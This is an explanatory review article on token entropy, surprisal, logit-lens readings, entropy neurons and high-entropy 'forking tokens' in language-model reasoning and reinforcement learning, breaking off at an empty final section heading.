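# Token entropy and effort measures: what they show about where a language model concentrates its computation

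## What does it mean for a language model to spend computation on a token?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and produces them one at a time. Producing the result of a long sum seems to take more work than producing the "of" in "instead of". Researchers have proposed several measures for finding the tokens at which a model works hardest. The best known is token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Other measures use values from inside the network or compare it with a smaller predictor. Judging these measures requires some idea of what "work" could mean here, which depends on how the network runs.

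### From text to the next token

Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities are called the next-token distribution. A program then either picks the most probable token or samples one, which means drawing it at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again.

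Nearly all current language models are transformers, and this description follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Given the prompt "42 + 20 - 15 =", the model first looks up an embedding for the last token, the equals sign. The embedding is a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. It passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, which is the only way information about 42, 20 or 15 can reach the equals sign. A small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron, then transforms the information at this position. Each part adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it, so at any depth the vector is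 the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix, the unembedding, to get one score per vocabulary item, and a standard function (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. If the model does the arithmetic correctly, it assigns most of the probability to "47".

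The computation that produces "47" therefore runs at the position of the equals sign, one place before "47" itself. Researchers usually use the computation "for" a token to mean the pass that produces it. The model also caches the attention keys and values it computes at each position. Later positions read from that cache, so the model does not have to process the earlier text again.

### Why every token costs nearly the same

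The model multiplies the vector by the same matrices in the same order whether the next token is the answer to a sum or the second half of a common phrase, and it always runs every layer. It therefore spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the token is to produce, which is the starting point of *What Does a Token Cost?* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2026).

Computation per token does increase a little as the text gets longer. *AgentTTS* (2025) gives the usual approximation for the number of arithmetic operations per token as 2M + 4LDt, where M is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, L the number of layers, D the width of the residual stream and t the number of preceding tokens. The first term covers the multiplications by the model's weights and is constant; *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) likewise finds that everything outside the attention operation itself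 takes the same amount of computation at any text length. The second term covers attention, which processes more positions as the text grows.

A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has about 6.4 billion such parameters if it follows the standard proportions in Kaplan and colleagues, so the constant term is about 12.9 billion operations. After 1,000 tokens of text, attention adds 0.5 billion, or 4 percent. After 10,000 tokens it adds 5.2 billion, or 41 percent, and at roughly 24,600 tokens the two terms are equal. (Kaplan and colleagues give a context term half this size, and they left it out of their training estimates because their contexts were short relative to the width of their models.) This growth depends only on a token's position. Each token takes about half a million more operations than the one before it, on a total of roughly 13 billion or more, whether or not the token is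 trivial.

Mixture-of-experts models also usually do nearly the same amount of arithmetic for every token. They contain many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a gate sends each token through only a few of them. The gate usually picks the same number of experts for every token, so its choice mainly changes which weights are used. Some models do vary the amount of computation by changing their depth from token to token, but a standard transformer does not.

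A measure that varies widely from token to token in an ordinary transformer therefore cannot be tracking the operations that the hardware executes. A claim that the model "works harder" at some token must mean something else.

### Three senses of spending computation

A token's *nominal computation* is the set of operations that the hardware executes for it. The formula above counts these operations, and they determine the electricity bill.

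*Effective computation* is the part of a network's computation needed to produce its output at a token. A network may run all 32 layers to reach a prediction that a fraction of them would have produced. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) makes this idea precise by treating a pass through the model as a graph. The nodes are the states of each token at each layer, and the edges are the individual operations that feed into them. A text of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer gives about five million edges. The method keeps only some of the edges, sets the rest to zero, and checks how closely the reduced network reproduces the original network's full next-token distribution.

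The size of the subgraph needed depends heavily on the search method and on how closely the subgraph must reproduce the model's output. In that study, about a thousandth of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. *Sparse or Dense?*, an earlier preprint by the same team (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026), reported traces averaging 30 percent of the graph for a comparable result in one seven-billion-parameter model, and concluded that computation is generally dense. The earlier method discards every edge below a set magnitude, while the later one ranks each edge against the others entering the same node and adds the strongest available. Each figure is an upper bound, because a better search might find a smaller subgraph that gives the same result.

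Du and colleagues look for the smallest model that can produce a given token, without examining the network's internals. Given the correct preceding text, a model with half a billion parameters reproduced 92 to 95 percent of the tokens in verified answers from a 72-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence that most tokens are easy, but weaker evidence about what the large model does internally, because a large network may use complicated computation even to produce an easy token.

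A model can also do *stored work*, which is computation at one position whose results it keeps and uses at later positions. The cache makes this possible, and training can encourage it, because an error at a later position also adjusts the weights according to what they did at earlier positions. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways this could happen. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something for later use that is irrelevant to the current prediction. With *breadcrumbs*, the features that serve the current prediction also happen to be useful later.

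To separate them, Wu and colleagues trained some models "myopically", blocking the part of the training signal that runs from later errors back to earlier positions. In their first, artificial task, a model sees a sequence of random numbers and at each step has to output either the current number or a sum of sines of the ten preceding numbers. Computing the sine of the current number never helps with the current output. Ordinarily trained two-layer models computed it anyway, stored it, and added up the stored values when they had to output the sum. The myopic models did hardly better than a model that always outputs zero.

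The result was much weaker on natural text. An ordinarily trained small GPT-2 model reached a prediction loss of 3.28, compared with 3.40 for the myopic version and 5.33 for a version with no access to earlier positions. Most of what GPT-2 gains from earlier positions thus seems to come from breadcrumbs, although the share from pre-caching grew with size in the larger models that Wu and colleagues tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Later results are mixed. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined Google's Gemma 2 and found that pre-cached features contributed less to predicting tokens further ahead than did features serving the immediate prediction. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that on path-finding tasks, the computation before an output carried considerable information about tokens well beyond the next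 one, while on text generated from a formal grammar, the information was mainly about the next few tokens. How much a model prepares in advance apparently depends on whether doing so helps with the task.

This complicates the measures. At a given position in the sine task, a model may only have to repeat the number it has just read. Its output there will look effortless, even though the model is also doing work for later steps.

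### One sum, three answers

The prompt "42 + 20 - 15 =" shows how much these senses can differ. Nominally, Llama-3-8B spends practically the same amount of computation on every token, because it runs 32 layers at each position. One might guess that the useful work is also spread out, with the model adding 42 and 20 when it reaches the 20, storing 62 there, and subtracting 15 at the end.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested this by removing computation until the model failed. For nearly the first half of the layers, they replaced the state at each position with an average over other sums of the same form. This kept general information ("this is a three-number sum") but erased the specific numbers elsewhere in the prompt. They then let the last position read from the others for only two layers. On problems of the form A + B - C that the full model got right, the reduced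 model gave the correct answer 94 percent of the time. The work that depended on the particular numbers could therefore wait until the middle of the network and then happen entirely at the last position, without an intermediate result such as 62 stored earlier. This shows only that late computation is enough, and the intact model could still be doing something redundant at the earlier positions. The finding is also narrow, because the same reduced model almost always failed when the researchers put simple two-number sums in a story about cookies.

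Now suppose that the model writes the steps out: "42 + 20 = 62, 62 - 15 = 47". Each token again takes about the same nominal computation. But the first "62" requires an addition, while the second requires little more than copying, so the second may well take far less effective computation. The result of the addition is also now in the text, where it is available to every later position. The model may have been almost certain of both 62s, in which case token entropy would be low at both, even though only the first required an addition.

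### Chain of thought and checkable rewards

In chain of thought, a model writes reasoning text, called a trace, before its answer. The number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another within a single pass. A trace gets around this limit because each generated token adds another full pass in sequence, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets out in its cost model. A model that writes 500 tokens before answering has run 500 additional passes. Chain of thought therefore raises the nominal computation for a problem but leaves the computation per token almost unchanged.

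Developers now train many models to write long traces by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times. A program checks each result, for example by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the code against tests, and returns a reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. Because the check covers only the outcome, common versions of the method give every token in a trace the same credit, whether it is a line break or part of the step that solved the problem. Much of the interest in per-token measures comes from the possibility of using them to identify the tokens that mattered, so that training could concentrate on those tokens.

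### Reading the middle of the network

Several measures use the logit lens, which reads a model's prediction at an intermediate layer. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so one can take the vector after, say, layer 12 and apply the output matrix to it as though the network ended there. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) write this as LayerNorm(h)·W in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, where h is the vector at the chosen layer, LayerNorm is a rescaling step and W is the output, or unembedding, matrix. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Applying the lens at every layer gives a sequence of provisional distributions, which in GPT-2 approach the final one fairly steadily. In the sums that Mamidanna and colleagues studied, the correct answer was among the top three candidates from around layer 24 of 32.

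The lens has a known weakness, which is that early layers may not use the output layer's coding. Training requires only that the *last* vector suit the output matrix. A network could rotate its vectors at layer 5 and rotate them back at layer 30 without changing its output, and the lens would show nonsense in between. The problem is milder in practice, but Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. They also compared the average probabilities that the lens gives to each vocabulary item with those of the final layer, and for most layers the two diverged by 4 to 5 bits. On the same kind of comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, diverged by 0.0068 bits. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top candidate in more than half of the layers was often the token that the model had been reading.

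Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer that converts its vectors into the form the output matrix was trained to decode. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several later lenses as variants of the same correction. The choice of lens can reverse the result. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that in early layers, very common tokens dominate the top candidates under the tuned lens, whereas under the logit lens most candidates come from outside the thousand most frequent tokens, probably because the vocabulary contains so many more of these rarer tokens. Even a well-calibrated lens shows only what can be read from a layer, not whether later layers use it. That is a causal question, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) classes the logit lens as correlational for this reason.

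A late-settling prediction might therefore mean that the model was still computing, or only that its earlier states were in a form the lens could not read. Entropy describes the final distribution, other measures follow the prediction through the layers or compare it with that of a shallow predictor, and estimates of computation density measure how much of the computation graph can be removed. For each measure, we need to ask whether it captures nominal, effective or stored computation, or none of these. Uncertainty at a token does not show that the model computed more there, and neither uncertainty nor extra computation shows that it was reasoning.

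## How is token entropy calculated, and what can change it?

Token entropy depends only on the probabilities that a model gives to the possible next tokens. The model computes these anyway, so measuring entropy takes almost no extra computation and requires no access to the model's intermediate layers. But anything that reshapes the distribution also changes the entropy, even if the problem stays the same.

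### Surprisal and entropy

Entropy builds on a simpler quantity, surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a particular token x:

S(x) = −log p(x)

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Base-2 logarithms give surprisal in bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Papers use both units, so an entropy of 0.7 without a unit could mean 0.7 bits or about 1 bit. The figures below are in bits unless marked otherwise.

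Entropy is the average surprisal of all the tokens that could come next, weighted by their probabilities. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, gives the standard formula, which goes back to Claude Shannon's information theory:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when every token is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the maximum is 15.6 bits. An entropy of 3 bits corresponds to a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

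Suppose a model is writing "Let us ... with the first equation" and gives "begin" and "start" a probability of 0.5 each. Each word has a surprisal of 1 bit, so the entropy is 1 bit. Later, the model multiplies two numbers, writing one digit per token. For the last digit, it gives 0.99 to the right answer and 0.01 to a wrong one, so the entropy is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. Entropy is about twelve times higher at the choice between two interchangeable words, although only the digit required arithmetic. A model that is worse at multiplication might have high entropy at the digit too.

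A program that samples from this distribution will draw the wrong digit about once in a hundred times. The surprisal is then 6.64 bits, but the entropy is still 0.08 bits, because entropy does not depend on which token is drawn. A search for high-surprisal tokens would therefore find this error, but a search for high-entropy tokens would not.

### Other measures of the same distribution

Two distributions can have the same entropy and quite different shapes. If four tokens have a probability of 1/4 each, the entropy is 2 bits. It is also 2 bits if one token has 1/2 and four others have 1/8 each, although here the model has a clear favourite. *Varentropy*, the variance of surprisal, separates these cases:

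V = Σ p(x) (−log p(x) − H)²

The variance of the surprisals is zero for the even split, where all the surprisals are equal, and 1 (in squared bits) for the distribution with a favourite. The *top-two margin* is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the runner-up, so it leaves out every token below second place. It is 0 for the even split and 0.375 for the other distribution. *SCATR* (2026), a method for choosing among several sampled answers, treats a larger margin as a sign of a more confident prediction.

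| Measure | "begin" or "start" (0.5, 0.5) | Last digit (0.99, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Surprisal of the likelier token | 1 bit | 0.01 bits |
| Surprisal of the other token | 1 bit | 6.64 bits |
| Varentropy | 0 | 0.44 bits² |
| Top-two margin | 0 | 0.98 |

*Self-certainty* works differently. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed it as a score for picking the best of several answers. It compares the model's distribution with a uniform one, in which each of the V tokens in the vocabulary has a probability of 1/V:

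C = −(1/V) Σ log(V · p(x))

Entropy weights each token by its probability, so the likely tokens contribute most of it, whereas self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so nearly all of it comes from the tens of thousands that have almost no chance of appearing. Self-certainty therefore depends mainly on how little probability the model gives those unlikely tokens, and hardly at all on how it divides the rest between the leading candidates. Suppose "begin" and "start" share 0.999 of the probability, and the other tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 share the remaining 0.001 evenly. Self-certainty is then about 10 bits, and it would be about the same at the digit if the remainder there were also 0.001. If the remainder shrinks to one millionth, self-certainty doubles to about 20 bits, while the entropy at the two synonyms falls only from 1.03 to 1.00 bits.

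### Comparing two distributions

Some of the measures in later sections compare two predictions, such as those of a middle layer and the last one. The usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions q and p over the same tokens, it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x) / p(x))

Levy (2008), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, describes KL divergence as the penalty for encoding one distribution, q, with another, p. It is zero if the two are identical, and its value can depend on which distribution is q and which is p. Suppose the logit lens gives two digits a probability of 0.5 each at a middle layer, and the final distribution gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence of the final distribution from the middle one is 0.92 bits. In the opposite direction it is 2.33 bits, because the final distribution gives only 0.01 to a digit that had 0.5 at the middle layer. If the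 final probability of that digit were zero, the divergence in this direction would be infinite.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (q + p)/2:

JS(q, p) = ½ D(q‖m) + ½ D(p‖m)

It is the same in both directions and always lies between 0 and 1 bit. For the two digit distributions it is 0.28 bits.

Entropy and self-certainty are also related through KL divergence. If u is the uniform distribution, self-certainty is D(u‖p). Reversing the direction gives D(p‖u), which equals log V − H, the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy.

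### Predictability and effort in human reading

Research on how people read linked predictability to effort earlier. In *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (2001), Hale proposed that the time a person needs to read a word is proportional to its surprisal. One of his examples was "the horse raced past the barn fell". Most people take "raced" as the main verb and expect the sentence to end at "barn". At "fell" they have to reinterpret the sentence as being about a horse that someone raced past the barn. Hale wrote a small grammar, estimated the probabilities of its main rules from parsed text, and after each word added up the probabilities of all the analyses that still fitted the sentence. At "fell" this total dropped by a factor of about 60, a surprisal of 5.9 bits, while no earlier word exceeded 1 bit. On this account, the effort consists of ruling out the analyses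 that the new word contradicts.

Levy derived the same quantity differently. He assumed that a reader has a probability distribution over all complete interpretations of a sentence and updates it after every word. He defined the effort of processing a word as the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old. A word with a probability of 0.01 eliminates interpretations that together held 99 percent of the probability, so each remaining interpretation becomes 100 times more probable. Because this ratio is the same for all of them, the divergence is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, which is the word's surprisal.

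Surprisal theory is about the effort people spend taking in a word that has just appeared. It does not carry over to a transformer's nominal computation, because a transformer runs the same layers at every position. It also gives no direct information about effective computation. Levy pointed out that any two processes that produce the same word probabilities lead to the same predicted difficulty, however much they differ inside. This is convenient for a theory of reading, but it makes it hard to infer a network's internal work from its output.

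Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *surprisal is Not a Theory*. They took 3,085 sentences for which people had supplied a missing word, usually the last one, and measured the probabilities that two small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, assigned to those words. The two models' final probabilities correlated at 0.92. Under the logit lens, however, GPT-2's probabilities changed sharply just before the output, while Pythia's rose gradually from layer to layer. The final probabilities don't show this difference, though the lens may exaggerate it because the two models arrange their vectors differently.

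Evidence from human reading supports entropy less strongly than surprisal. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) distinguishes readers' responses to a word's surprisal from their anticipation of it, which would depend on the expected surprisal, or entropy. *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (2022) found effects of entropy beyond those of surprisal across four datasets, but in general only surprisal predicted delays on the following words. According to *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024), Wilcox and colleagues could improve their predictions of reading times by adding entropy to surprisal, but replacing surprisal with entropy made them worse.

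Hale's paper received a Test of Time Award in 2026, but surprisal theory is still disputed. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes a way to test it. If surprisal fully explained difficulty, the relationship between surprisal and reading time in ordinary sentences should also predict reading times for sentences like the one about the horse. According to *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026), surprisal underpredicts how hard such sentences are for people.

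*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) makes the more basic objection that, for almost any pattern of reading difficulty, one can construct a language model whose surprisal matches it by making each word's probability proportional to exp(−difficulty). Surprisal theory therefore predicts nothing until someone chooses the language model on independent grounds. For two decades researchers mostly assumed that the best model of written text was the right choice, but several studies have found that beyond a certain size, better models predict human reading times less well. So even for people, the relationship between probability and effort depends on which model supplies the probabilities.

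### What changes entropy when the problem stays the same

Programs that generate text usually divide the model's scores by a number called the temperature, T, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. The entropy at the multiplication digit is 0.08 bits at T = 1, but it falls to 0.015 bits at T = 0.7 and rises to 0.44 bits at T = 2. The entropy for the two equally likely synonyms stays at 1 bit at every temperature. The ratio between the two entropies is therefore about 65 at T = 0.7 and a little over 2 at T = 2, even though nothing inside the network has changed. An entropy value is hard to interpret unless the researchers state whether they calculated it before or after applying the temperature.

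Many studies also use only part of the distribution, because the software running the model returns only the most probable tokens. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the top 20 log-probabilities, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and computes the entropy. The cutoff hardly matters when the top 20 tokens hold nearly all the probability. But the result can never exceed log 20, or 4.3 bits, so the method shrinks differences among the most uncertain tokens. It can even rank a more uncertain token below a less uncertain one. In an artificial extreme case, one token has a probability of 0.3 and 7,000 others share the remaining 0.7 evenly. The full entropy is 9.8 bits. After the top 20 are rescaled, the leading token has 99 percent of the probability and the entropy is 0.08 bits, the same as for the nearly certain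 digit.

Token entropy also depends on how text is divided into tokens. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, each digit has ten options and an entropy of at most 3.3 bits. A tokeniser that treats three digits as one token allows a thousand options and up to 10 bits. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* attributes the low entropy of numbers in mathematical reasoning to the limited choice of digits. That can only be part of the explanation, because a model that gave all ten digits equal probability would still have an entropy of 3.3 bits, well above that of a choice between two synonyms. Tokenisation can also add entropy when there is no uncertainty about the content. As Katz notes, a model may divide the probability for one answer among "Paris" with a leading space, "Paris" without one, and "PARIS". An even split between two of these gives 1 bit, the same as an even split between "begin"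 and "start". A later section covers how to separate variation in wording from variation in content.

To score longer stretches of text, researchers often average over tokens. Kang and colleagues average over a whole answer, while *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) averages self-certainty over each sentence. An average doesn't show where the uncertainty was. A 20-token sentence with one token at 3 bits of entropy and 19 at zero has a mean of 0.15 bits, and so does a sentence in which every token has 0.15 bits. Adding 20 more zero-entropy tokens to the first sentence would halve its mean, although the 3-bit choice would be unchanged. Some variants in *SCATR* score only part of a trace, such as its last 2,048 tokens or its least confident stretches. This reduces the dilution but gives researchers more settings to choose.

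Finally, a model can score text that it did not write. In Katz's experiments, the prompt ends just before a rating from 1 to 5, and the model assigns a surprisal to each of the five numbers without generating anything. Reading studies do something similar with human text. When a model samples its own text at a temperature of 1, average surprisal and average entropy agree in the long run, because entropy *is* expected surprisal. With other people's text they can diverge widely. If the text follows a distribution q and the model predicts p, the average surprisal is

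H(q) + D(q‖p)

If a writer uses two words equally often and a model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the model's entropy is 0.08 bits, but its average surprisal on the writer's text is 3.33 bits. Of this, 1 bit is the writer's own entropy and 2.33 bits come from the mismatch between writer and model. The preceding text also affects entropy, since a person's half-finished argument may be one the model would rarely have produced itself. Entropies measured on given text are therefore not directly comparable with those from a model's own traces.

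### Neurons that adjust entropy

Training can also change entropy. Reinforcement learning tends to lower it, as the next section describes, and ordinary training produces neurons whose main role seems to be adjusting it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these *entropy neurons* work. They are in the last layer and have unusually large output weights, but have almost no direct effect on the scores of individual tokens.

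Entropy neurons act through the last two steps of the network, LayerNorm and the output matrix. In GPT-2 Small, the output matrix converts a vector of 768 numbers into token scores, but about a dozen directions in that space barely affect the scores. Entropy neurons write mainly to these directions. LayerNorm, which comes before the matrix, divides the whole vector by its standard deviation. If a neuron adds a large amount in one of these directions, the standard deviation rises and LayerNorm shrinks everything else. All the differences between token scores then shrink by the same factor, while the ranking hardly changes. This resembles raising the temperature. If the neurons halved the score difference at the multiplication digit, the probability of the right answer would fall from 0.99 to 0.91 and the entropy would rise from 0.08 to 0.44 bits.

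To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how the model's prediction loss changed over 25,600 tokens of text. They then repeated the measurement with the LayerNorm scale held constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly selected neurons, but it substantially reduced the effect of six entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction, so those six act largely through the rescaling. They found entropy neurons in five model families, in models with up to seven billion parameters.

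One of these neurons seems to hedge against confident errors. When GPT-2 Small reads a passage of 100 tokens twice, its entropy falls sharply during the repetition because the model can copy. Preventing the neuron from rising above its earlier average activation reduced the entropy by up to another 70 percent. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but limited the loss when the model was confidently wrong. Entropy at a token can therefore reflect a late adjustment of confidence as well as the range of candidates left by the earlier layers. The adjustment may still be informative, since it responds to the context. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether these neurons regulate copying more generally.

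Later work supports the mechanism and shows some of its limits. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced LayerNorm in GPT-2 models with a fixed scaling and retrained them briefly. In GPT-2 Medium, the three strongest entropy neurons stopped having any effect, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 (probably in nats), and the model became overconfident. Its prediction loss on web text was still only 0.03 higher than that of a model retrained for the same amount with LayerNorm intact. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the neurons' loss of effect explains only part of the overconfidence.

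*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied this with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal states down into many directions. Some directions in the nearly ignored space also changed the output entropy through the normalisation step, while others had a negligible effect. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after the additional training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. These neurons therefore do not seem to explain why that training changes a model's confidence.

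## Where is entropy high in written-out reasoning?

Most tokens in a chain of thought have very low entropy, and a small minority have high entropy. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that the high-entropy tokens mark the points where the reasoning could take different directions, and that reinforcement learning improves a model mainly by changing its behavior at those points. Their study is the main reason researchers treat token entropy as a guide to the important parts of a trace.

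### A long tail of uncertain tokens

Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba, the problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. They sampled more than a million tokens at a temperature of 1 and calculated the entropy at each one. Entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64 percent of the tokens, which means that the most likely token had a probability of more than 99.8 percent. It was above 0.672 for only 20 percent. The values are presumably in nats, so the upper threshold is 0.97 bits, about the entropy of a choice between two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

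A larger sample from other models shows the same pattern. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 45.9 million tokens from three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) on seven datasets. The 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. The average entropy of a trace therefore depends almost entirely on how many uncertain tokens it contains and how uncertain they are.

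Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy of every token that occurred more than 100 times, then listed the 100 tokens with the highest averages and the 100 with the lowest. The highest group included "wait", "however", "unless", "thus", "also", "since" and "because", as well as words that introduce an assumption or a definition, such as "suppose", "assume", "given" and "define". The lowest group was mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions. Guan and colleagues also found that the biggest contributors to entropy were mainly transition words, but they included only complete English words in that comparison, which excluded symbols, line breaks and parts of words.

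Because entropy does not depend on which token is drawn, a high value at "wait" means that the model could well have written something else, perhaps "so" or "therefore". It will probably state its answer after "therefore" but check its work after "wait". Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens *forking tokens* for this reason. The name fits less well when a model gives "thus" and "so" similar probabilities but would continue in the same way after either. The next section covers experiments that resample high-entropy tokens to test whether the continuations differ.

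Forks are also not necessarily a sign of good reasoning. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) compared the tokens of successful and failed attempts during training. About a quarter of all tokens had high entropy. The two groups had nearly identical distributions at low entropy, but failed attempts consistently had a larger share of high-entropy tokens. Guan and colleagues use a surge in entropy as a signal to stop. Their method divides the average entropy of the most recent stretch of a trace by the average for the whole trace so far, and ends the reasoning when the ratio exceeds a set limit, on the assumption that the model has begun reasoning in circles.

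### Changing the temperature at forking tokens

Wang and colleagues first tested the importance of forking tokens without any training. They set one temperature for tokens with an entropy above 0.672 and another for the rest, varied one while holding the other at 1, and measured accuracy on both years of AIME. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy considerably more at forking tokens than at the others. Raising it gave much better results at forking tokens than at the others, where an increase could make the model write nonsense. They also report that a moderate increase at forking tokens improved accuracy.

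Part of this difference follows from arithmetic. Take the earlier example of a digit that the model gets right with a probability of 0.99. At a temperature of 0.7, the risk of drawing the wrong digit falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 700, so the lower temperature hardly affects the text. At a temperature of 2, the risk rises to about 1 in 11, and a trace contains many such tokens. Low-entropy tokens would respond this way even if high-entropy tokens were all choices between synonyms. The loss of accuracy from *lowering* the temperature at the forks is more informative, because it suggests that variety there helps the model reach correct answers. We wouldn't expect that loss if the choices at the forks didn't affect the answer.

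### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The more influential experiment concerned reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which usually gives every token in an attempt the same credit. That credit is the attempt's *advantage*, a score that compares its reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and two of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

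Wang and colleagues used a version of this method called DAPO, but trained only on the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch of attempts, discarding the training signal from the rest. They compared this with ordinary DAPO, which learns from all tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 answers per question, for all tokens and then for the top 20 percent only.

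| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six mathematics tests | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 | 5,849 → 7,227 |

When Wang and colleagues trained models on only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy, the smallest model did as well as when it learned from all tokens. The two larger models improved, and the gain grew with size. Training the 8B model on only the other 80 percent lowered its performance substantially. The exact share mattered little for the 8B model, which did about equally well with the top 10, 20 or 50 percent. The larger models did slightly worse with the top 10 percent and clearly worse still with all tokens.

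They attribute this to exploration. A model can learn only from solutions it generates, so it benefits from continuing to sample several approaches for a while. Training on the top 20 percent of tokens kept average entropy higher than training on 10, 50 or 100 percent, and training on the bottom 80 percent made it much lower. They suggest the 8B model lacked the capacity to benefit from the extra exploration.

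There is also a simpler reason why low-entropy tokens teach a model little. Softmax determines how strongly an update acts on a token's score. When the model has sampled a token x with probability p(x), the update to that token's score is proportional to

A · (1 − p(x))

For one of two equally likely words, the factor is 0.5. For a digit with a probability of 0.99, it is 0.01, fifty times smaller, because a nearly certain model has little room to become more certain. Low-entropy positions still produce an occasional large update when the program draws the unlikely token, and discarding these positions may have made training steadier. On this view, entropy identifies the tokens at which the next-token distribution can easily change. *GMTS* (2026) uses this property directly by selecting training tokens according to the size of their gradient, or how much each would change the model. *Which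 Tokens Matter?* (2026) selects them by a relative measure of surprisal, which takes into account the token that the model drew.

Wang and colleagues did not train a model on a random 20 percent of tokens, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from choosing high-entropy tokens and how much from using fewer tokens. Training on the bottom 80 percent failed, which shows that the choice matters. The models trained on forking tokens also wrote answers that were 24 to 61 percent longer on average, which gave them more computation for each problem. Length alone can't explain the gains, because the 8B model wrote 37 percent more and improved by only half a point.

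The advantage carried over from mathematics to programming problems with the 32B model, but it is less certain outside the Qwen family. When Wang and colleagues applied DAPO directly to Llama-3.1-8B, the model solved only about 1 percent of the training problems and often repeated itself, so they trained it on 10,000 correct solutions written by a Qwen model before applying DAPO again. Training on only the forking tokens still did better than training on all tokens, but both versions scored so low on AIME that Wang and colleagues call this result less convincing.

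### How few choices training changes

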